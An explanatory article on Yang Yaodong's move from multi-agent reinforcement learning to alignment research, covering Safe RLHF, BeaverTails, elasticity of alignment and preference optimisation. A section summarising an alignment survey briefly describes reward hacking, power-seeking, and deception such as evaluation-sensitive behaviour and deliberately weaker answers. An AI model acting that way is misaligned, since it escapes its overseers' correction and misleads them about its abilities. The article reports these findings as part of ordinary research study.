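# Yang Yaodong's move from multi-agent reinforcement learning to AI alignment

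## Who is Yang Yaodong, and what was the multi-agent research about?

Yang Yaodong (杨耀东), who publishes in English as Yaodong Yang, is a computer scientist at Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He became known for his work in multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), the study of programs that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Since 2023 he has led PKU-Alignment, one of China's best-known groups in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values.

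Yang took a bachelor's degree at the University of Science and Technology of China, a master's at Imperial College London and a doctorate at University College London. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Yaodong Yang*, a biography for a 2024–2025 fellowship, he also worked as a senior manager at the insurer American International Group, a principal researcher at Huawei UK and an assistant professor at King's College London before joining Peking University. In December 2022 he was in charge of the university's research theme on multi-agent systems, according to its page *Multi-Agent* (2022). A year later, the organisers of SCAI, a Singapore conference on AI, introduced him in *Yaodong Yang* (2023) as head of the PKU Alignment and Interaction Lab (PAIR Lab), working on reinforcement learning, AI alignment and multi-agent systems.

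Yang's university pages still list multi-agent research. Peking University's *LLM Safety Alignment Center*, the page of a Shanghai centre where he is chief scientist, lists value alignment alongside multi-agent systems and game interactions. His staff profile, Peking University's *Yaodong Yang*, lists reinforcement learning, multi-agent systems and game theory, but not alignment. That profile is probably old, since it credits him with some 70 papers, while the Singapore organisers already counted more than 100. A journal article on robust MARL from October 2025 is better evidence that he continued the earlier work. It appears in an author index, *Yaodong Yang*, which lists at least 243 papers since 2017.

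### Reward, policy and human feedback

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training changes the policy to raise the expected total of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many methods use the Q-function, Q(s, a), which is the total an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent with good estimates of Q can favour the actions with the highest values.

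All this assumes that a single number can express what someone wants. Yang and Wang (2020), in *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective*, justify the assumption with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which says that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions of rationality acts as if it were maximising the expected value of one utility function. The theorem shows that this function exists, but not how to find it. In a game the rules define the reward, but nobody can write rules that score a chatbot's answer for being useful or decent.

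Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets around this by learning the reward from people. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score r, to account for the annotators' choices. The language model then plays the part of the policy, and RL trains it to produce answers with high scores. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference in their scores:

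P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scored response to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training picks the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change them. A single score has to reflect everything the annotators care about, which Yang's group later changed in Safe RLHF by scoring harm separately.

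### Several learners in one world

Yang's earlier research mostly studied multiple agents learning together, with their rewards taken as given. The standard model is the Markov game, or stochastic game. It has N agents, a set of states, and a rule for the probability of the next state. Each agent has a set of actions and a reward function. The rewards and the next state depend on the joint action, meaning what all the agents do at once.

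Yang and Wang illustrate the difference with two cars at a crossing, each of which can yield or rush. Either driver does best by rushing while the other yields. If both reason that way, they crash. So there is no best action for one car until one knows what the other will do, and game theory offers the Nash equilibrium instead: a set of strategies from which no single player gains by changing strategy alone. Formally, a joint policy π\* is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent j, every state s and every alternative policy πʲ,

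vʲ(s; π\*ʲ, π\*⁻ʲ) ≥ vʲ(s; πʲ, π\*⁻ʲ)

where vʲ is agent j's expected discounted reward and −j stands for everyone else. At the crossing, "one rushes, the other yields" is an equilibrium, and it comes in two versions. Nothing in the definition settles which car goes first.

Finding an equilibrium is hard even with two players (PPAD-hard, in complexity theory terms), and Yang and Wang warn that the time needed could grow exponentially with the size of the game. Learning an equilibrium is also difficult because each agent's environment includes the other agents, which change as they learn. For example, a car that has learned to rush among timid drivers can no longer rely on that behavior once the others grow bolder. Proofs that single-agent methods converge no longer apply because they assume an environment with fixed rules.

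Another problem is that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. N agents with A actions each have A^N joint actions, and a Q-function over joint actions needs a value for each one in every state. If each car at the crossing has two actions, two cars have four joint actions and twenty cars have more than a million.

### Responding to the average

In *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018) addressed the problem of scaling to many agents with a technique from physics. Physicists work out how one magnetic spin behaves among very many by using the average effect of its neighbours instead of tracking each one. The method applies this idea to learning agents in four steps.

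1. Assume that agent j's Q-function is an average of pairwise terms, one for each neighbour k: Qʲ(s, a) = (1/Nʲ) Σₖ Qʲ(s, aʲ, aᵏ). Who counts as one of the Nʲ neighbours depends on the application.
2. Write each action as a list of zeros with a single one in it, and average the neighbours' lists. The result, the mean action āʲ, is the share of neighbours taking each action.
3. Treat each neighbour's action as the mean plus a deviation, and expand Q around the mean as a Taylor series. Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the first-order term vanishes. The authors show that the second-order remainder is bounded if Q is smooth, argue that among similar agents the remainders tend to cancel, and drop them. What survives is Qʲ(s, aʲ, āʲ): my action against the average of yours.
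4. Learn that smaller function. After each move, shift the estimate a fraction α of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Each agent then chooses its next action with probabilities that depend on its Q-values given the latest average, the new actions produce a new average, and the cycle repeats.

With 100 agents and five actions each, a full Q-function has 5^100 values for every state, about 8 × 10^69. If 40 of the other 99 agents take the first action, 30 the second, 20 the third, 9 the fourth and none the fifth, their mean action is roughly (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.09, 0). The hundredth agent then compares only five Q-values, one for each of its own actions given that average. A table covering every average that 99 agents could produce would have about 22 million entries per state, compared with 350 for four neighbours on a grid. In practice a neural network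 replaces the table. Besides the state, its input is ten numbers, five for the agent's own action and five for the average, however many agents there are.

Averaging removes information about what each neighbour did, even when one neighbour matters far more than the rest. The approximation therefore suits large groups of more or less interchangeable agents. The lost information may matter little there, because real participants often see only aggregates anyway. Yang and Wang give the example of financial traders, who can see the exchange's order book but not each rival's position.

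Yang and colleagues also proved that the learned values converge to those of a Nash equilibrium if, in every one-step game that comes up during training, the equilibrium is either the best possible outcome for all agents at once or a saddle point. At a saddle point, no agent gains by deviating and none is hurt when the others deviate. The two-car crossing meets neither condition, because each car prefers a different equilibrium and the car that rushes is badly hurt if the other one stops yielding. They acknowledged that the requirement is strong and reported that in practice their algorithm seemed to converge without it.

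Their clearest experiment is a task called Gaussian Squeeze. Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 9, and the group's score depends on the total x through the formula x · e^(−(x − 400)²/200²). The agents are like traffic controllers who each release a few cars onto a main road, where too few waste the road and too many jam it. They ran the task with 100, 500 and 1,000 agents and compared two mean-field algorithms with four others, including plain Q-learners that ignore the other agents. Every method did well with 100 agents, but with 500 and 1,000 only the mean-field methods learned, finding a good allocation within a few iterations.

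The 100-agent result is weak evidence because the score peaks at a total of about 445, and 100 agents choosing at random already average a total of 450. A thousand random agents average 4,500, where the score is practically zero, so the larger runs are a better test. The authors attribute the rivals' failure in those runs to noise, because when hundreds of agents are trying things out at once, no single agent can tell what its own choice contributed.

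The results were more mixed in a second test, a simulated battle between armies of 64. Mean-field Q-learning clearly beat independent Q-learning, but independent Q-learning did far better than the paper's other mean-field algorithm, an actor-critic method, which trains a separate network to choose the actions. So averaging over neighbours helped, but the choice of underlying learning method mattered at least as much.

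Researchers still use the mean field approximation, and *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from it. Yang and Wang mention an application to taxi dispatching in China. The wider field now has a graduate-level monograph, *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### A survey of the field, and a way to take turns

Yang wrote the 2020 overview with Jun Wang while both were at University College London and Huawei. It surveys existing MARL methods and sorts them by the kind of game they can solve: games where all agents share one interest, zero-sum games, games of mixed interests, and games with populations so large that mean-field methods apply. Most algorithms could handle only two players, usually in zero-sum games, and Yang and Wang judged the theory to be about ten years behind that of single-agent RL.

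They listed "Safe and Robust MARL" as one direction for future work, with self-driving cars as the example. Safety there means that an algorithm stays within a predefined zone, leaving it as rarely as possible, even during training. The passage covers limits on behaviour, but not where the reward comes from or whether it captures what people want.

One of the stronger later results concerns how agents should update their policies. Trust-region methods, a family of single-agent algorithms, allow only small changes to a policy at each step, which in theory guarantees that performance never falls. (Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, a simplified member of the family, later became a standard tool for RLHF.) *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021), with Yang as corresponding author, showed that the guarantee fails when several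 agents update at the same time.

In their counterexample, two agents choose numbers and both receive the product as their reward. On average the first chooses −0.25 and the second 0.25, so the expected reward is about −0.06. The limit on step size lets each average move by at most 1. If both agents move at once, the first goes up to 0.75 because its partner's average is positive, and the second goes down to −0.75 because its partner's average is negative. Either move alone would have raised the expected reward, but together they lower it to −0.56. If the second agent waits until the first has moved, it sees a positive average and goes up to 1.25 instead, which raises the expected reward to 0.94.

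The paper's general solution is for agents to take turns updating. Kuba and colleagues proved that in a cooperative game, the advantage of a joint action (how much better it is than the current policy's average) is a sum of one term per agent, with each term treating the earlier agents' choices as fixed. If the agents update one at a time in random order, and each either improves its own term or stays put, the total cannot fall. The process tends towards Nash equilibria. These results strictly hold only for an idealised procedure, which the two practical algorithms, HATRPO and HAPPO, approximate.

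In experiments on three maps from the video game StarCraft II, HATRPO, HAPPO and the existing method they were compared with all won every match, and Kuba and colleagues concluded that the test was too easy to separate them. On simulated robots whose limbs each count as a separate agent, HATRPO and HAPPO beat the established methods, and HATRPO's lead grew with the number of agents. *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation* (2025), by other researchers, builds on this work by testing two modified versions of HATRPO against the original. Kuba and colleagues had proposed a different next step, adding safety constraints to both algorithms.

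## How did the research turn to language models, and what did Safe RLHF achieve?

Yang and several co-authors took that next step in October 2021, drawing on safe reinforcement learning, a branch of RL in which an agent maximises its reward while keeping a separate measure of harm, called the cost, below a limit. Yang's group later applied the same idea to chatbots, so the safe RL papers connect its earlier and later work.

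### Maximising reward under a limit

Safe RL looks for the policy π that solves this problem:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b

Here J(π) is the policy's expected total discounted reward, C(π) is its expected total discounted cost, and b is the limit on that cost. A task can have several costs, each with its own limit. Suppose a self-driving car earns reward for arriving quickly. If its designers have only the reward to work with, they must decide how many saved minutes make up for running a red light, whereas a separate cost lets them set a limit on how often the car may run one. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the limit must be chosen carefully, because a loose one leaves the agent unsafe and a very strict one can ruin its performance.

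*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021), on which Yang was corresponding author, had already extended this problem to teams of agents. All the agents share one reward, but each has its own costs and limits. They update their policies in turn, as in the earlier trust-region work, but each must also keep its estimated costs within its limits. Gu and colleagues proved that if the steps are small enough, the reward never falls and every intermediate policy respects every limit. The proof again covers an idealised procedure, which two practical algorithms approximate. One of these, MAPPO-Lagrangian, penalises costs and adjusts the weight of the penalty as the agents learn, a method Safe RLHF also uses.

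In May 2023, Ji, Zhou and colleagues released *OmniSafe*, a software library with dozens of safe RL algorithms. They tested it on simulated robots, but they already wrote of "unaligned RL agents" and described safe RL as a way to align agents with harmless intentions. Six of the eight people who wrote the Safe RLHF paper, including Yang, also worked on this library.

The earliest record of the group's work on language models is from the same month. On 20 May 2023 the Chinese electronics site EEPW reposted an article from the technology outlet Machine Heart, *国内首个可复现的RLHF基准,北大团队开源 PKU-Beaver(2)* (2023). According to its title, a Peking University team had open-sourced PKU-Beaver, "China's first reproducible RLHF benchmark". The article compares Beaver, a model trained with Safe RLHF, with the Alpaca model it started from, and reports that GPT-4 tended to rate Beaver's answers as safer. Alpaca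 is a version of Meta's Llama, which came out in February 2023 according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models. The group therefore had a working system about three months after Llama's release.

The BeaverTails dataset appeared in July 2023, and *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) described the full method in October. By the time the paper appeared at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, Yang's affiliation had changed to Peking University's Center for AI Safety and Governance.

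Yang's own reasons are harder to establish. The papers cite the sudden rise of language models and the harm they could do, but papers in the field commonly open this way. No interview or talk has turned up in which Yang explains the change, though one may well exist in Chinese. The publications show that when open language models arrived, the group already had a method for raising one score while limiting another, and the software to run it. That probably made the move easier, but whether it was the motive is unknown.

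### Judging each answer twice

In most safe RL, researchers write the cost function by hand, for example by counting collisions. For harmful text, the group instead learned the cost from human judgements, much as RLHF learns the reward.

For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) started with questions that other researchers, mainly at Anthropic, had written to provoke harmful answers. Alpaca-7B, a small chat model from Stanford, wrote several answers to each question. More than 70 annotators then assessed the answers in two stages.

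1. They checked each question together with its answer against 14 categories of harm. They labelled the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any category.
2. They ranked the answers to the same question twice, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. In the harmlessness ranking, a safe answer always had to come above an unsafe one.

The categories include violence, hate speech, privacy violations, financial crime, self-harm, child abuse, and "controversial topics, politics". Annotators judged each question and answer together, so a pair with a dangerous question could still be rated safe if the answer removed the danger.

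The larger of two releases contains 333,963 safety labels for 99,734 distinct question–answer pairs, each judged about 3.3 times. The abstract gives 333,963 as the number of pairs, but that figure includes repeat judgements. Annotators also supplied 361,903 comparisons for each of the two rankings.

Ji and colleagues explain the two rankings with the example of a user who asks how to make methamphetamine. A clear, accurate recipe is the most helpful answer and also the most harmful. An annotator who can give only one overall ranking has to decide alone how to weigh helpfulness against harm, and different annotators will weigh them differently.

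The evidence that two rankings give cleaner data is mixed. Dai and colleagues found that annotators agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave a single overall preference, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately. In the larger BeaverTails release, however, agreement on the separate rankings was only 62.39% and 60.91%, where random choices would give 50%. Annotators agreed much more often, 81.68% of the time, on the simple question of whether a question-answer pair was safe.

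The labels also reflect the judgement of particular annotators and researchers, so a model trained on them learns what those people considered harmful. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators had similar cultural backgrounds. Dai and colleagues report that about 200 people applied for the annotation work and that the 70 who stayed had to match the research team's answer key at least 90% of the time. The team also required 90% agreement when it spot-checked finished batches.

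The successor dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), combines human and AI labelling. It has 265,000 question–answer pairs, 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity, from minor harm that people recover from without help to severe harm that calls for a national or international response. The list of harms is also a choice, and the new one includes endangering national security and disrupting public order but no longer includes controversial topics and politics.

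Other researchers soon used the group's work. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) uses 10,000 items from BeaverTails in its experiments and relabels them with the group's trained reward and cost models, which it treats as the ground truth.

### How Safe RLHF trains a model

Safe RLHF first trains two scoring models. The reward model R is trained on the helpfulness rankings with the standard Bradley–Terry method. The cost model C is trained on the harmlessness rankings and gives higher scores to more harmful answers.

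The cost model needs something extra. Bradley–Terry scores are only relative, which is fine for a reward, where more is better, but a limit needs a fixed zero. Dai and colleagues get one from the safety labels. They give each answer a sign s, which is +1 if annotators called it harmful and −1 if they called it harmless, and they add a term to the training that raises the value of

1 / (1 + e^(−s·C))

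A harmful answer scores 0.88 on this term if its cost is 2, but only 0.12 if its cost is −2. Training therefore pushes the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. This is equivalent to comparing every answer with an imaginary one exactly on the border between safe and unsafe.

The ideal would be to maximise the expected reward while every possible answer has a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues write this down and then give it up, because RL has no straightforward way to guarantee something about every answer. They limit the average instead:

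maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

The constant d is a safety margin that the developers choose. A larger d forces the average cost further below zero.

Safe RLHF solves this with the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a penalty. The language model trains to maximise the reward minus λ times the cost, so a larger λ penalises harm more heavily. Suppose a harmful answer A has reward 3 and cost 1, and a harmless answer B has reward 2 and cost −1. Then A scores 3 − λ and B scores 2 + λ. At λ = 0.2, A scores higher, by 2.8 to 2.2, but B scores higher once λ exceeds 0.5, and at λ = 1 it leads by 3 to 2.

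Developers could pick λ by hand, but in Safe RLHF it adjusts itself during training. After each step the algorithm takes a running average of recent costs, adds d to get the violation V, and updates the multiplier:

ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α · λ(old) · V

The learning rate α controls how fast λ changes. If λ is 1 and α is 0.1, λ rises to about 1.22 when V is 2 and falls to about 0.82 when V is −2. If the model gives too many answers like A, λ therefore rises until B becomes the better choice. Once the average is safely below the limit, λ falls and training can focus on helpfulness again.

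Limiting the average cost has a weakness, because harmless answers can offset harmful ones. A model that gives the harmful answer A half the time and the harmless answer B the other half has an average cost of zero, which exactly meets the limit when d = 0. Raising d to 0.5 still allows A a quarter of the time. One extremely harmless answer with a cost of −5 can offset five harmful ones with a cost of 1 each.

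### Three rounds of Beaver

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B because it gave both harmful and harmless answers, which left room to measure improvement. They ran the procedure three times and called the results Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round the current model answered a set of prompts, annotators labelled the answers, and the team trained new reward and cost models before running RL. From the second round on, researchers also tried to provoke harmful answers from the latest model and added the prompts that succeeded to the set.

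On the team's own test prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% for Alpaca to 2.45% for Beaver-v3. Human judges also rated Beaver-v3 above Alpaca, by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, that means winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

Safe RLHF also tested penalties for harm that were fixed in advance, at seven values from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high penalties improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 did better, but the version that adjusted the penalty during training still beat them on both goals in GPT-4's evaluations.

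These were strong results for a small model in 2023, with some caveats. The group's own annotators decided which test answers were harmful, so the 2.45% measures how well Beaver learned their standard. The cost model's accuracy at telling safe answers from unsafe ones fell from 95.62% in the first round to about 85% in the next two, perhaps because the new prompts were harder. The tests also covered only single questions and answers, whereas a user in a real conversation can approach a harmful request gradually.

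To see how much of the gain came from separating helpfulness and harmlessness, the group compared Safe RLHF with ordinary RLHF trained on one overall ranking in both datasets. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won against its own starting point.

| Data and starting model | One ranking: helpful | One ranking: harmless | Two rankings: helpful | Two rankings: harmless |
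|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, Alpaca-7B | 65.1 | 68.6 | 85.6 | 82.6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Alpaca on Llama 1 | 81.4 | 86.1 | 87.3 | 86.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Alpaca on Llama 2 | 84.3 | 88.6 | 87.4 | 94.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Alpaca on Llama 3 | 82.5 | 86.8 | 87.8 | 92.5 |

The models trained on two rankings won every time, but their lead shrank from at least 14 points with the early data to at most 6 with the later data. Ordinary RLHF may have done badly at first partly because its labels were poor. The models trained on two rankings also had the self-adjusting penalty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using two rankings.

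### Did Meta adopt the same design?

Yang says in his slides that Meta adopted the same architecture for Llama 2 and Llama 3. This is partly true of Llama 2. Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) describes separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, on the grounds that it is hard for a single model to do well at both. Meta's annotators also labelled answers as safe or unsafe.

A common source is a more likely explanation for the similarity than Meta borrowing the design. For the conflict between helpfulness and safety, Meta and the Peking University group both cite a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, which had also released separate sets of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. PKU-Beaver was public by 20 May 2023, and Llama 2 came out in July, after what Meta calls several months of research and more than a million human comparisons. The Safe RLHF paper came out three months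 after Llama 2.

Dai and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 2 paper as an example of an approach in which developers must balance reward and cost by hand, and they present the automatic adjustment of λ as their improvement on it.

The claim is weaker still for Llama 3, although Meta's paper on it, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), appeared late enough that Safe RLHF could have influenced it. According to *LLMs4All*, Meta trained Llama 3 with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Unlike Safe RLHF, standard DPO has no cost limit or multiplier. Meta also tried PPO, the RL algorithm behind Safe RLHF, and found that DPO needed less computing power and performed better.

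### What the original left unproved

Gu and colleagues proved in 2021 that their idealised multi-agent procedure stays within its limits at every step. The Safe RLHF paper offers no such proof and relies on experiments instead. Other researchers have since worked on the theory.

In April 2026, Liu, Kline and Wei pointed out in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the original Safe RLHF algorithm had no guarantee of how fast it approaches the best policy, and proved one for two algorithms of their own. Like Safe RLHF, both alternate between improving the policy and adjusting the multiplier, but they do without the reward and cost models and ask people for new judgements at every step. The proof assumes that some policy meets the limit with a margin, and that people's choices follow a known formula such as Bradley–Terry. It also assumes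 that the policy can freely set the probability of each action in each state, which a neural network with shared parameters cannot do. The theorem therefore shows that the constrained problem is solvable in principle, but not that Beaver's training found the best solution.

Even if training ends with a safe policy, the model can be unsafe for a while along the way, because the multiplier rises only after costs exceed the limit. This matters if people see or use the intermediate versions, as the annotators in Safe RLHF did. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (November 2026), Chen, Huang and colleagues replaced the multiplier with a penalty that grows without bound as the policy nears the limit. They proved that, with high probability, every policy they run during training stays within the limit, provided that the starting policy does.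 In their experiments, the multiplier method repeatedly exceeded the limit and theirs never did, but the multiplier method came closer to the best possible reward. Their guarantee also requires many human judgements. In the leading term of their bound, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of judgements by 256.

Both theorems still concern expected totals, so even a policy that meets the limit throughout can give a harmful answer. They also take human judgements as the standard. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) point out in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* that the learned models in Safe RLHF add another source of error, because if the cost model misjudges an answer, the policy learns from the mistake. They add that Safe RLHF treats each answer as an isolated decision, and conclude that it does not carry over directly to tasks such as controlling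 a robot, where every action affects the next and small errors build up over many steps.

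## How has Yang's account of the difficulty of alignment changed?

Safe RLHF rests on the fairly hopeful idea that a model will learn to be both helpful and harmless if people judge the two separately. Yang's group has since questioned how long the effects of such training last, and Yang has predicted that RLHF will become unsuitable for very large models. Most of the papers have many authors, with Yang usually the senior one, so they are better evidence of the group's views than of his own. His seminar slides show his own views more directly.

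### A map of the field

*AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the whole field in October 2023, the same month as the Safe RLHF paper. It has 24 authors at five universities, and Yang is the corresponding author. The survey had reached its fourth version by February 2024, and ACM Computing Surveys accepted it in September 2025.

"AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey" sets four aims for an aligned system. The system should keep behaving well in unfamiliar or hostile conditions (robustness) and respect human norms and values (ethicality). People should be able to work out how it reaches its decisions (interpretability), and to direct and stop it (controllability).

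"AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey" divides alignment work into two halves. Forward alignment is training, which includes RLHF and methods for keeping a system aligned on inputs unlike its training data. Backward alignment is checking and governing the trained system through safety tests, study of the model's internal workings, audits and regulation. The checks change the requirements for the next round of training, so the two halves form a cycle.

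The survey traces most failures to two causes. In reward hacking, a system earns a high score without doing what people wanted. In goal misgeneralisation, it learns the wrong goal even though the score was right. The survey's example of the second is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent is trained to reach a coin at the end of each level. When testers move the coin, the agent often ignores it and runs to the end of the level. Safe RLHF mainly addresses bad scores, and better scores would not have helped here, because reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same score in training.

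Ji and colleagues also discuss systems that seek power. Money, computing resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a capable system may try to gain them without anyone asking it to. They cite a proof by Turner and colleagues (2021) that the best policies tend to seek power in decision problems that meet certain conditions. They also cite experiments by Perez and colleagues (2023), who found that language models often suggested power-seeking actions and that RLHF strengthened the tendency.

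Their evidence on deception is more mixed. One example is a simulation of evolution in which digital organisms evolved to reproduce more slowly whenever the experimenters were evaluating them. Another is language models giving worse answers than they could. This is weak evidence, since a poor answer may be a mistake rather than an attempt to mislead.

### Why alignment might not last

The survey lists many difficulties without treating any one as the root of the rest. Eight months later, the group proposed a more basic obstacle. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that an aligned model tends to return towards its pretrained behaviour when trained further, a tendency they call elasticity. The paper tries to explain other researchers' earlier finding that a little extra training can weaken a model's safeguards, even if the new data is harmless.

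The explanation starts from the link between prediction and compression. A program that predicts text well can also compress it well, by giving short codes to likely continuations. Training a model to predict its data is therefore equivalent to training it to compress that data.

1. Write all text as strings of 0s and 1s, and arrange the strings in a branching tree. The weight of each branch is the share of the data that follows it.
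2. Assume that a model of limited size can learn only the upper layers of the tree.
3. Pool the pretraining data and the alignment data. The weight of each branch is now an average over the two datasets, in proportion to their sizes.
4. Add a small third dataset, which stands for further training, and work out how much worse the model compresses each of the first two.

If k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data, the result is roughly

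loss of fit to alignment data ≈ k × loss of fit to pretraining data

up to a constant factor. Suppose the pretraining data has a million units and the alignment data 1,000, so that k is 1,000. If ten units of new data worsen the fit to the pretraining data by 0.0001, they worsen the fit to the alignment data by about 0.1. Multiplying each change by the size of its dataset gives 100 in both cases. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. If one spring is 1,000 times stiffer than the other, a pull that stretches the stiff one by a millimetre stretches the other by a metre.

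The third step is weak because pooling the data ignores the order of training. Suppose refusals follow a certain dangerous request 1% of the time in the pretraining data and 99% of the time in the alignment data. With k at 1,000, a model that followed the pooled data would refuse (1,000 × 1% + 99%) / 1,001, or about 1.1%, of the time. Real aligned models often refuse, since developers train them on the alignment data last. The factor of 1,000 therefore doesn't predict how any actual chatbot will behave.

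The main limitation the paper acknowledges is that its proof assumes a Pareto distribution, in which a few answers account for most of the data. It calls for studies of the real distribution. The paper also has a slip in its notation, since the formula for its measure of compression gives higher values to better compression, while the theorem and the text treat higher values as worse.

The experiments don't depend on the theorem. In one set, the team saved three snapshots of a model during alignment training and collected answers from each. They then trained earlier snapshots on later answers (forward) and later snapshots on earlier answers (backward). Training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. The gap ranged from almost zero (0.1719 against 0.1721) to substantial (0.2268 against 0.3229). But the two directions use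 different texts as targets, so part of the gap may arise only because the earlier snapshots' answers were easier to predict.

In another set of experiments, the team trained models on varying amounts of desirable text, either positive film reviews or safe answers from BeaverTails, and then on text of the opposite kind. The models trained on larger amounts of desirable text started out better, but they got worse faster and ended up behind the others. After the early drop, the decline levelled off. Ji and colleagues interpret the drop as a return to pretrained behaviour and the levelling off as a sign that the model had almost returned to it.

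They then compared three Qwen models, with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that the larger ones dropped faster at first and more slowly afterwards. They found the same pattern with more pretraining, using three versions of the small model TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

These results are suggestive, but the largest model in the size test has 7 billion parameters, and the amount of pretraining data varies only by half. The results cannot show that the effect keeps growing in models many times larger. Larger models may also learn faster from any new data, however that data changes their behavior. Ji and colleagues say in the abstract that elasticity increases with model size, but in the limitations section they leave a quantitative analysis of that question to future work.

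Even if the theory is wrong, the practical worry is serious, because anyone can retrain an openly released model, and alignment that is easy to undo then gives limited protection. Ji and colleagues suggest removing harmful material before pretraining, but consider this expensive.

The group has also connected elasticity with deception. In *Deceptive Alignment & Thinking Monitor in LLMs*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, Ji uses the spring analogy to explain how models may resist alignment. But the two problems are different, because a model can slip back into old behaviour under new training without hiding anything from its supervisors. None of the elasticity experiments tested whether a model was concealing a goal.

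### When preferences go in circles

In October 2024 the group took up a problem with RLHF's objective. RLHF gives each answer a single score, which assumes that people's preferences put answers in a consistent order. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), on which Yang was the corresponding author, starts from the objection that a population's preferences can be circular.

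Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for each pair.

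Wang and colleagues follow earlier researchers in treating the problem as a game instead. Two players each submit an answer, and each player's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer. The two payoffs always add up to 1, and the solution is the Nash equilibrium:

π\* = arg max over π₁ of min over π₂ of P(π₁ preferred to π₂)

The policy π\* is the one that does best against its toughest opponent. In the example, it gives each answer a third of the time, so any opponent wins exactly half of the comparisons. A model that always gave A would lose two thirds of the comparisons to one that always gave C.

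The difficulty is reaching the equilibrium. If the model favours A, the best reply is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A again. Standard methods can therefore circle the equilibrium forever without reaching it. The average of all the model's versions converges, but using it means storing and running many language models.

One known remedy is to penalise the model for moving away from a fixed reference model. Training then settles quickly. Each step multiplies the remaining distance by at most 1/(1 + ηα), where η is the learning rate and α is the strength of the penalty. If ηα is 0.1, fifty steps leave less than 1% of the original distance. But the penalty changes the game, so training settles at the equilibrium of the changed game instead of the original one.

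Magnetic Preference Optimization moves the magnet once training has settled, making the current model the new reference before training starts again. Wang and colleagues prove that each new solution is closer to the equilibrium of the original game and that the sequence converges to it. This is their main result, because it means developers need to keep only the final model. The fast rate applies within each round, but the theorems about the whole sequence of rounds give no rate. In practice, the method moves the magnet after a preset number of steps, because it is hard to tell when training has settled.

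To test the method, the team trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for three rounds, using prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. On prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, its average cost fell from 6.37 to −11.38 under the Safe RLHF cost model, which scores harmless answers below zero. With GPT-4o as judge, the trained model won 79.5% of comparisons with the original model and lost 9.6%. A version trained on the same number of prompts without playing against itself won 30.1% and tied in most.

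Self-play clearly helped, but the test provides little evidence about circular preferences. Wang and colleagues chose safety because it is a single, well-defined quality, so people's preferences about it are less likely to be circular. In a second test, on the general abilities of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, four rounds of self-play raised the average score on six benchmarks only from 33.16 to 33.95.

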